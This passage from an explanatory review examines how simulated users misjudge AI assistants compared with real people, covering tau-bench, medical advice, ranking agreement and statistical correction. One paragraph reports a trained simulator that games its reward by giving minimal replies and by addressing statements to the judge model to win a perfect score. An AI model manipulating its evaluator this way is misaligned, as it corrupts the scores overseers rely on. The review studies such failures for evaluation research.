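GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" because they are cooperative, provide details early and rarely get angry. These behaviours plausibly explain the higher success rates, but the study did not vary them one at a time to see which of them raises success. It also tested only one assistant, so it cannot show whether simulators would raise other assistants' success rates by the same amount.

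The choice of simulator can matter as much as the difference between two assistants. With GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Model playing the customer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The assistant was the same in every row, so it does not explain the spread of nearly 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the τ-bench tasks during training. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

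They then compared simulated customers with people on 18 of the shop tasks. To choose these, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o playing both the customer and the assistant, and picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes to five. The simulated success rate over the 18 tasks is therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%, but the gap was larger at some levels of simulated success. On the tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

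Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. A task on which the assistant would succeed 20% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row ($0.8^5\approx0.33$), which gives it a simulated success rate of 0%. The assistant would have done somewhat better on such tasks in new simulated conversations too. This selection effect does not explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, though that result rests on three tasks.

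The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the assistant's mistakes and might neglect how it handles users who misunderstand or leave something out.

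Neither study used real customers, and the high share of user errors also points to this weakness. Someone who has read about Daiki Johnson's air purifier on an instruction sheet can overlook a detail that the real buyer would know, and the scoring program then records a failure. This would make customers look harder to serve than they are. But role-play could also make them look easier to serve. A participant has little reason to get angry about a stranger's refund, and Zhou and colleagues used a language model to filter out conversations in which participants had not followed the instructions with reasonable effort. The remaining data include few people who give up early or ignore half of what the assistant writes, as some real customers do. The 63.6% is therefore a success rate with conscientious role-players, and nobody has measured how much it differs from the rate with customers who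 have something at stake.

### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

A simulated customer may resemble some groups of people more than others. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They also recruited people in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 participants. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The calibration error is the difference, in percentage points, between success rates with people and with simulated customers, averaged across the six levels of difficulty.

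| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but there is stronger evidence for a difference between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

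The calibration errors should be read with more caution. Each group in the table had about 160 conversations across six levels of difficulty, or about 27 per level. With so few, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 7 points, because chance differences in either direction add to the error instead of cancelling. Differences of 2 or 3 points between groups therefore mean little.

The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, because they had removed cues about identity and behaviour from the simulated customers' instructions. One generic customer cannot match two groups if the assistant serves one better than the other. If a new version of the assistant differed only in understanding African American Vernacular English better, tests with the generic simulated customer would probably not show the improvement.

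### Simulated users as raters

Evaluators also ask simulated users to rate the assistant. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants answered eight survey questions after each conversation, on topics such as efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use the assistant again. Language models then answered the same questions about the same conversations.

GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to average, rated most aspects of the experience too highly. On the three-point question of whether the assistant felt human-like, its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the length of the scale. Its ratings of overall performance were too high by 18% of the scale. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

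A rater that gives nearly every conversation a high mark makes it hard to show that one assistant is better than another, even if it treats every assistant equally. It may also favour an assistant whose style resembles its own, which this study could not test because it used only one assistant.

The text of a conversation may not contain enough information about how the user felt. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with an AI assistant. After each conversation, the participants reviewed it and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at every turn. A judge model's estimates of satisfaction had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with these reports. Other people who read the conversations did no better, at 0.155. The judge model and the outside readers agreed much more with each other (0.579) than either did with the shoppers.

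An automatic check of the outcome avoids guessing at feelings, but its results did not match people's judgments either. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the τ-bench program scored 180 of the 495 conversations as 0, but participants judged 70.6% of these to be successes. They also judged 33% of the conversations that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. A passing score was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the customer would call the conversation a success.

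The program was not necessarily wrong in all those cases. Some τ-bench tasks do have known errors, and when a request has more than one acceptable solution, the program can mark a valid one as a failure. But a customer can also be satisfied because they haven't noticed a mistake. In the flight example, policy B moves the wrong flight for 20% of customers, and half of them don't notice. Those who don't notice might well report a success that day, and the program would be right to score the conversation 0. Ratings and database checks measure different things, and a simulated rating is a poor substitute for either.

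### Patients looking for advice

Customer service is a fairly easy setting, since the customer knows what they want and the assistant carries it out. A user seeking medical advice has to decide which facts to mention and then what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*.

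In one study, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of ten everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to choose the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

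Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many participants did not include it in their answers.

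Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and add no new symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than people did. They chose the right level of care in 57.3%, compared with about 43% for people.

If simulated patients outperformed people by the same amount in every situation, their results would still show which situations are hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each model tested, predicting people's accuracy in each situation from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored 10 points higher in situations where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01,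 so the simulation gave no useful indication of where people would struggle. Each slope is based on only ten situations, so the margins of error are wide, and a single model played all the patients.

The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, they chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none. Among the real participants, one who described the signs of a brain haemorrhage was advised to seek emergency care, while the model told another, who wrote a very similar message, to lie down in a dark room. If a simulated patient always asks in much the same way, extra runs are unlikely to reveal such differences.

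Like the τ-bench participants, these people were acting out a situation, without the pain or worry of a real illness. They also used models from 2024, and newer models might draw out more of the missing information.

### Asking the simulator to behave more like a person

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like their participants by revealing information gradually, varying its tone, expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification, pushing back, and showing frustration after errors.

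| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Clarifying questions | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Uncertain messages | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
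| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

As intended, the new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to disclose information. But it also made the simulator twice as uncertain as people, and the simulator sent emotional messages less often despite the instruction to show frustration. The index fell by more than 6 points.

Some of that fall may come from how the index treats rare behaviour. Each behaviour score depends on the ratio of two values, so a drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers that score from 100 to 70, although it amounts to only a handful of messages in 50 conversations. The rise in calibration error from 0.18 to 0.29 is harder to dismiss, because it means the assistant's success rates with the supposedly more human customer were further from those with people. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with a narrower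 instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the calibration error for some of the groups where it had been large. A prompt can change a specific habit, but its effect on success rates needs to be checked against people each time.

### Training on what real users wrote

A more thorough remedy is to train a model on real users' messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* trained UserLM-8B this way on 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. The model then learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the real user had stopped writing.

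UserLM-8B, a model built to simulate users, was trained from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant, because this worked better than starting from a finished assistant. Assistants asked to play users tend to slip back into helping. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 38.9% of the time, compared with 94.0% for UserLM-8B. UserLM-8B was also much better at recognising when a conversation should end. A detector of AI-written text gave its messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's and 90% for real users' messages.

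GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant in mathematics and programming tasks when UserLM-8B played the user, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played both sides. The researchers take the lower score to be more realistic, but no people did these tasks, so there is no human score to check this against. UserLM-8B also added demands that were not in the original task, such as a particular function name or a ban on a built-in command, in 43.8% of cases, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real users do make such demands, but a simulator that invents them can make a task harder without making it more realistic.

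The τ-bench results add to this doubt. UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below many models that were only prompted. It gave 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers and email addresses per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with all four specially trained simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. If the assistant fails because a simulated customer gave the wrong order number or forgot what it wanted, the failure is not evidence that realistic users are harder to serve.

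A larger project by the same research group avoided some of these problems. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined 62 public datasets into a collection of 21.4 million interactions, including chats with AI assistants, online discussions and psychology experiments. When a conversation lacked information about the speakers, they had a language model describe who was speaking and what they wanted, using only the first 60% of the turns so that the description could not reveal the ending. They trained base models on this collection, then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for 23 tests of human-like behaviour. Finally, they trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on the specialists' best responses.

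On the τ-bench tasks, which were not part of its training, this model scored 93.2 for reactions, close to people's 93.5 and above the best score among earlier simulators, GPT-5.1's 88.1. The reaction score counts emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in all of the user's messages, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake. A simulator could therefore score highly by being annoyed as often as people are, but at the wrong moments. On the full index, the model still came slightly behind DeepSeek-V3.1 because it was worse at matching people's ratings and success rates, which are arguably the most important components for comparing assistants.

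Rewarding a simulator for seeming human can also teach it to exploit the scoring. In one of the group's tests, a judge model subtracted points for each mistake, and the simulator learned to give short replies such as "I'm fine", which left little room for mistakes. In another, up to a quarter of the simulator's conversations included statements aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the relationship between the characters deserved a perfect score. The researchers largely removed both behaviours by changing the rewards and penalising attempts to influence the judge.

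### Meeting an unfamiliar, bad assistant

A simulator that imitates logged users perfectly could still fail with a different assistant. For example, if policy A's log contains no wrong bookings, a simulated customer trained on it would have no examples of how people react when policy B makes one.

Meshi and colleagues designed their clothes-shopping study to test this kind of guess. They built two assistants and randomly assigned shopping tasks to them without telling participants. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful assistant with a good search system. The rest went to one that misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant details and searched an incomplete description of the catalogue. People reported frustration more than twice as often with the bad assistant (0.16 compared with 0.06 on the study's scale) and less satisfaction (0.23 compared with 0.38).

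The researchers then compared three simulated shoppers. The first had only a prompt, which told it, among other things, to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples before each message. The third was a model trained on people's messages. In the main test, all three talked to the bad assistant, but the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good one.

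The two simulators that learned from people became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers did. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account of the work also titled *ConvApparel*, report that the prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient. The simulator that used examples also adapted in the opposite direction when its examples came from the bad assistant and it was tested with the good one. This is encouraging because it suggests that some of what a simulator learns from one assistant's users carries over to another's.

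However, the behaviour of all three simulators still differed statistically from people's on most measures, whereas two separate groups of people were indistinguishable from each other. A classifier that the researchers trained to spot simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and even a simple program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. As with the dashes in τ-bench, the differences these programs detected may not affect how an assistant performs.

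A judge model measured frustration by reading the conversations, and its ratings overstated the difference between the two assistants when the researchers checked them against people's own reports. The simulators' reactions therefore resemble people's as an outside reader would see them, but may not match how the shoppers felt.

The study also covers only one kind of bad assistant, whose confusing replies give the user plenty of reasons to object. Policy B sends a clear and confident message about the wrong booking, which is a much easier mistake to miss.

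## Whether simulated and real users prefer the same policy

A simulated user can behave unlike real people and still pick out the better of two policies, provided it misjudges both by about the same amount. The score that policy $k$ gets with simulated users has three parts:

$$\hat V(\pi_k)=V(\pi_k)+b+d_k.$$

Here $V(\pi_k)$ is the policy's score with real users. The shared bias $b$ is the simulator's average error across the policies in the comparison, and the policy-specific bias $d_k$ is the rest of its error for policy $k$. Subtraction removes $b$:

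$$\hat V(\pi_1)-\hat V(\pi_2)=\big[V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2)\big]+\big[d_1-d_2\big].$$

Suppose two policies would score 60 and 64 out of 100 with real users. One simulator scores them 72 and 76. Both scores are 12 points too high, but the second policy still leads by 4. Another simulator scores them 75 and 72, which reverses the order. This could happen because the simulated user volunteers facts that the first policy would have failed to ask for, as with the airline assistant that only writes "Happy to help!". The errors are 15 and 8 points, so $b$ is 11.5, $d_1$ is 3.5 and $d_2$ is −3.5. The two simulators inflate scores by almost the same amount on average (12 and 11.5 points), so an evaluator who checked only the average error would think them equally good.

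Testing only one policy with people does not correct a wrong ranking. Suppose the evaluator learns that the second simulator overstates the first policy's score by 15 points and subtracts 15 from both scores. The scores become 60 and 57, so the wrong policy still scores higher. For the same reason, a human study with one fixed assistant, such as the study Zhou, Sun and colleagues used to rank simulators, cannot test whether a simulator ranks two assistants correctly.

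A simulated user that is too easily pleased also creates policy-specific bias, because it raises the worse policy's score the most. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user wants a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant made the image files and another supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator, but the same simulated user called both results "perfect".

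How much of the error cancels depends on the simulator and on what the evaluator compares. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured this for opinion surveys, comparing countries instead of policies. Six language models answered 60 questions as residents of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their average answers with real survey results. About 65% of the variance of the averaged error came from error shared by all the countries, which cancelled in a comparison between two of them. The other 35% doubled because a difference contains both countries' errors, leaving about 70% of the original variance. This is consistent with the modest fall in the average error from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points.

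Zerhoudi also used human answers from seven of the countries to correct the estimates for the other five. This reduced the error for single countries from 19.4 to 12.9 points. The correction left the differences between countries unchanged because it subtracted the same number from each country's estimate.

### Getting a human ranking

Rank agreement is how closely the order of policies under simulated users matches their order under real users. A common measure is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. If $m$ policies form $C$ pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ pairs that they put in opposite orders, then

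$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

$\tau$ is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Nine policies form 36 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.67 means the simulator orders 30 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly. Each misordered pair lowers $\tau$ by the same amount, whether the two policies are nearly equal or are the best and the worst. A high $\tau$ is therefore easier to get when the policies differ widely in quality.

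The human ranking also needs matched conditions. An evaluator can assign people to policies at random or have every person use all the policies. Using the same people removes the effect of differences between harsh and generous raters, but what they learn from one policy carries over to the next. Randomising the order balances this out only if users learn the same amount from every policy. Flight customers who start with policy A learn to name the booking, which helps B when they use it next, but those who start with B usually learn nothing that would help A.

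### From booking systems to chat assistants

An early comparison, *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), used an agenda-based simulator to test 16 systems that book restaurants, trains and the like, then had 100 paid workers try each of five of them. The last column shows how many percentage points the simulator overstated success by.

| System | Success with simulator | Success with people | Overstatement |
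|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 62% | 18.9 |
| 16 | 48.5% | 23% | 25.5 |
| 11 | 47.7% | 23% | 24.7 |
| 13 | 40.4% | 14% | 26.4 |
| 6 | 27.8% | 27% | 0.8 |

The simulator ranked System 1, the clear winner, first. It overstated success by an average of 19 points but barely overstated System 6's, so System 6 came last of the five in simulation and second with people. Of the ten possible pairs, six kept their order, three reversed and one was tied in the human results, which gives a $\tau$ of about 0.3. With 100 people per system, the gap between 27% and 23% could easily be chance, but the 13-point gap between Systems 6 and 13 is harder to dismiss.

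Systems 6 and 13 use the same component to track what the user wants. System 6 then follows handwritten rules and picks stored sentences, while System 13 replies using a neural network trained on MultiWOZ, the dialogue collection that also supplied the simulator's language. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that the shared training data limits both the systems and the simulator. That would help explain why System 13 did so much worse with people, whose phrasing differs from that in the collection.

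Takanobu and colleagues describe the agreement between simulation and people as moderate, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. But they report a separate correlation for each system, so these figures do not measure whether the simulator ranks the systems correctly. Success was also measured differently, since a program scored the simulated dialogues and the workers judged their own. They recommend simulation mainly for early development, when differences between systems tend to be large.

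*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger comparison with language models. Its 107 paid participants held 909 conversations, each with one of nine assistants, to work on a mathematics problem or a document such as an email or a blog post. Participants chose the problem or topic, and the researchers assigned the assistant at random. Conversations took more than 20 minutes on average, and participants then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o later played the participants, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated the simulated conversations.

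The main finding is that detailed user profiles make simulated users agree more closely with real ones. GPT-4o wrote each profile from a participant's real conversation, noting habits such as message length and how the participant gave feedback. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in two rankings and, like $\tau$, runs from −1 to 1. Compared with no profile, the best profile raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A simulated conversation with this profile cost about 10 cents, compared with more than 5 dollars for one with a person.

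These correlations cover 27 groups rather than nine assistants, because each assistant has separate scores for three levels of difficulty or three types of document. If every assistant gets lower ratings on hard problems, part of the correlation can come from reproducing the effect of difficulty, even if the simulator's ratings don't identify the best assistant. In document writing, people also gave similar ratings to all the assistants except the two Phi-3 models, so a simulator that only rated those two lower would correlate fairly well with people's ratings.

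The profiles may also reflect how people reacted to the particular tutor they met. If someone pushed back a lot against a poor tutor, their profile would describe a person who pushes back. The simulated version of that person may then push back against the same tutor because of the profile rather than because of anything the tutor does. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues list this as a known fault of simulators, in which dissatisfaction with one assistant becomes a permanent trait of the user. This fault could make a simulator look accurate for assistants that people have already tried without making it better at evaluating new ones.

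Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, including several that no participant had used. All 18 faced the same profiles, so the conditions were well matched. But in document writing, 17 of the 18 had average interaction-quality ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. A correlation of 0.7 across groups that included two clearly weak models gives little reason to trust the order within such a narrow range.

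### Wrong about individuals, right on average

The closest match between a human experiment and its simulation is in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the human experiment, 530 people from 52 countries each used four assistants without knowing which was which. Participants wrote one opening message, saw four replies side by side, continued all four conversations and then ranked them. They did this four times on different subjects. Because the conversations ran in parallel, no assistant came first or last, although people could still carry an idea from one conversation to another.

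One of the four assistants was an ordinary Llama model, and another had a description of the user in its instructions. The researchers had further trained the other two on preferences from participants in an earlier study, and one of these also adapted to the individual user. People ranked the individually adapted model highest, followed by the other trained model, the ordinary model and the one with the description.

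GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using profiles that included demographic details and the person's own account of their values. Over 1,855 matched rounds, the simulated users put the four assistants in the same order as people did, and the assistants' estimated strengths correlated at 0.98 with those from the human data. In single rounds, however, the average $\tau$ between the simulated ranking and the person's own was only 0.11. The simulated user picked the person's favourite 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings in the same round also agreed imperfectly, but much more closely (0.57).

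A simulator can be nearly useless for predicting what one person will prefer and still recover the assistants' average ranking, because errors that don't depend on the assistant cancel over many rounds. One such error was the simulated users' position bias. They ranked the assistant that came first in their prompt as the best 44.9% of the time and the one that came last only 7.2% of the time, whereas people had only a slight preference for the last position. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every round, so the bias affected all four assistants equally. If they had always listed the same assistant first, the bias would have favored that assistant by far more than the real differences between assistants.

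In another version, GPT-4o ranked the participants' conversations instead of holding its own. It agreed better with individuals ($\tau=0.22$), and the correlation between the estimated strengths rose to 0.99, but it swapped the top two assistants. With four assistants, a high correlation mostly means that the simulator has separated the strong pair from the weak pair. Participants had only a slight preference between the top two, whose average ratings differed by 1.46 points out of 100, and their final choices of a favourite did not reliably separate them. The swap is therefore not a serious error, but a developer using this version to choose between the two would get the wrong answer despite its higher correlation.

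The two trained models also wrote longer replies. People and simulated users favoured longer replies to about the same degree, so this shared preference may explain some of their agreement on how the models rank on average. That agreement might be weaker for assistants that differ in a quality that people detect but GPT-4o does not.

### Close contests and expert labels

Two versions of the same assistant should be easier to compare than unrelated assistants, because a simulator probably makes similar errors with both. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) provides some evidence for this from assistants that recommend products. A language-model simulator generally ranked systems with a common design in order of users' satisfaction, but struggled with a more diverse set. Its scores differed from real users' by 0.015 on average, compared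 with 0.107 for an older agenda-based simulator, so close scores did not ensure the right ranking. However, versions of one assistant also tend to be close in quality, so even a small bias specific to one policy can reverse their ranking.

A study of search systems shows how much harder it can be to compare systems that perform similarly. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) used three annual test collections of information-seeking conversations. For each collection, assessors working for NIST, the US standards agency, had labelled how relevant passages of text were to the user's questions. The researchers built 12 search systems and had a language model, acting as the user, rate its satisfaction with each system's top five passages. They then compared the resulting ranking of the systems with the ranking based on the assessors' labels.

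| Test collection | All 12 systems | Six closest systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 2024 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 2025 | 0.91 | – |

In 2024 and 2025, the language model ordered about 63 of the 66 pairs of systems as the experts did, and in 2023 about 55. Among the six systems closest in quality in 2023, it ordered only 10 of 15 pairs correctly, which is compatible with guessing. When the researchers added two systems that the organisers of the 2023 test had run, one of them ranked third of 14 by the expert labels but 10th by the language model's. Six systems are too few to explain why the model ordered systems of similar quality so much more accurately in 2024.

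The expert labels record whether a passage is relevant. Nobody used these 12 systems to search for information, so the labels do not show whether a person would have phrased the question well enough to find the passage, read it or given up before it appeared. The agreement with the labels also did not depend on the simulated user's personality. In 2023, $\tau$ was 0.79 without the persona and 0.72 when the researchers repeated the scoring with it. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore credit the agreement to the language model's ability to judge relevance. The agreement is good evidence that a judge model can stand in for an expert assessor here, but weak evidence about whether simulated conversations lead to the right choice of assistant.

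### Whether realism improves the ranking

Zerhoudi and colleagues also made their simulated user more realistic by fine-tuning a small language model on messages that people had written for the test collections. Before fine-tuning, a classifier distinguished simulated messages from human ones with an AUC of 0.88. AUC here is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen simulated message as more artificial than a randomly chosen human one. After fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.45, no better than guessing. Three human readers each spotted the untuned simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in no more than 11. Prompting alone, even with examples of real messages, never brought the classifier's AUC close to 0.5.

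To see whether this realism mattered, the researchers ran a search with each simulator's queries and compared the results with those from the human queries. They measured quality with nDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, over the first five passages. In a common form, it is

$$\text{nDCG@5}=\frac1Z\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $g_i$ is the relevance of the passage in position $i$, and $Z$ is the value of the sum for the best possible list. A perfect list scores 1, and a list with nothing relevant scores 0. Relevant passages count for less the further down they appear.

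On the 2024 collection, human queries found very little and had an average score of 0.016. The untuned simulator wrote long, complete requests that scored 0.136 higher. Telling it to write briefly reduced this overestimate only to 0.087. The fine-tuned simulator's overestimate was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. Human queries found nothing relevant in 86% of the turns. In those turns, the untuned simulator found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned one. A company that required a score of at least 0.05 before releasing a search system would have approved this one with the untuned simulator and rejected it with the fine-tuned one.

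Yet the ranking of the 12 systems did not improve. This is weak evidence against realism, because the ranking test used queries from the test collection, so nothing the simulated user wrote could affect it. The overestimate also may not cancel when systems are compared. It was large in 2024, when human queries found little, and close to zero on an easier set from 2023. A search system that interprets vague queries well would help people a lot but would hardly help a simulated user who never writes one. The researchers measured the overestimate with only one retrieval method, so they could not test whether it differs between systems.

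*ChatBench* (2025) found a similar problem when people answer test questions with an assistant's help. A prompted simulator could not reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how often people and the assistant together would be right. Fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations brought its results closer to those of real users. If simulated users rarely make mistakes, it is hard to measure how well an assistant catches them.

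*SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) directly tested whether realistic simulators rank systems better, using web search, where the simulated user clicks on results. It measured how easily a classifier could tell four simulators' sessions from real ones and how well each simulator ranked ten search systems, again with relevance labels as the reference. The position-based simulator, the cascade simulator and the one that imitates a language model all consider both a result's relevance and its place in the list. The rank-only simulator clicks on high-placed results whether or not they are relevant.

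| Simulator | TREC: classifier AUC | TREC: $\tau$ | AOL: classifier AUC | AOL: $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 0.577 | 0.778 | 0.910 | 0.822 |
| Cascade | 0.768 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 1.000 |
| Language-model style | 0.804 | 0.956 | 0.896 | 0.956 |
| Rank-only | 0.747 | −0.067 | 0.919 | 0.067 |

On the AOL search log, the classifier detected the position-based and rank-only simulators about equally easily. The position-based simulator ranked the systems well, but the rank-only simulator was useless because its clicks ignore relevance and so contain no information about which system finds better results. On the TREC sessions, the three simulators that respond to relevance ranked the systems better the easier they were to detect.

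Pooled over both collections, the classifier's score had almost no correlation with ranking agreement ($r=0.09$). Two other measures predicted agreement somewhat better. It tended to be higher for simulators that clicked about as far down the list as real users did ($r=-0.43$ between the mismatch and $\tau$) and for those whose overall patterns of actions were closer to real ones ($r=-0.40$). This evidence is weaker than 48 independent data points would provide, because the points come from repeated runs of just four simulators on two collections. The ten search systems were also artificial mixtures of correct rankings and random noise.

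With assistants that produce working files, the most faithful simulator was again not the best at ranking. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had six simulators replay 351 real projects, such as building a web app or a game, with nine assistants. They based the human ranking on about 1,000 other real sessions per assistant, using a judge model to count how often users accepted the work, asked for corrections or rejected it. The simulator scored as most like the real users overall agreed with the human ranking on 26 of 36 pairs of assistants ($\tau$ = 0.44). A simulator following the SimulatorArena recipe was less faithful but agreed on 30 pairs ($\tau$ = 0.67). A difference of four pairs among nine assistants could well be due to chance. The same judge model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any errors it makes in both would count as agreement.

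Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether existing methods of evaluating simulators would detect a bias towards one assistant. They instructed a simulated user to excuse a chosen assistant's errors and praise its work more warmly. Three earlier sets of measures, including SimulatorArena's, did not reliably give the biased simulator a lower score, but the team's own measure of agreement with the human ranking did. When all the sampled conversations with the favoured assistant were biased, this measure scored the unbiased set higher 99% of the time. When only one conversation in ten was biased, the figure fell to 55%, close to chance. The measure also requires a human ranking of the same assistants, which a developer with a new assistant does not yet have.

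These results make sense if a simulator mainly needs to react realistically to the differences between the policies. For the flight assistants, the simulated customer would need to leave when A asks a question, and notice when B moves the wrong flight, about as often as real customers do. It could get both rates badly wrong and still score high on general human likeness.

### Correcting the difference with a small human sample

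An evaluator who can afford a few human comparisons can use them to estimate the policy-specific bias and subtract it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap predictions with a small number of real measurements. For two policies, let $\hat D_i$ be the difference between their scores with simulated users in scenario $i$, and let $D_j$ be the difference with real users in scenario $j$. The estimate is

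$$\hat\Delta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat D_i}_{\text{simulated difference}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(D_j-\hat D_j\big)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

The simulator runs on all $N+n$ scenarios, and people take part in only $n$ of them. If those $n$ are a random sample from the same pool as the others, the correction equals $-(d_1-d_2)$ on average, which cancels the error in the simulated difference. The estimate is then right on average even if the simulator is poor, although a poor simulator makes it less precise.

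Suppose the first policy leads by 3 points in simulation, with a standard error of 1.5. That is two standard errors, and many evaluators would declare a winner. In the scenarios that people also tried, the first policy's lead is on average 5 points smaller with people than in simulation, with a standard error of 3. The corrected difference is $3-5=-2$ points. Because the two parts come from separate scenarios, their squared standard errors add up:

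$$\sqrt{1.5^2+3^2}\approx3.4.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −8.6 to 4.6, so either policy could be better. If the true difference is 2 points, determining which policy is better would take a standard error of about 1. The evaluator could achieve that with roughly 6 times as many simulated scenarios and 14 times as many human ones.

The simulation saves human effort only if it can predict in which scenarios people will do better with one policy than with the other. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $D$ and $\hat D$ across scenarios. If the two vary equally, then

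$$\mathrm{Var}(D-\hat D)=2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(D),$$

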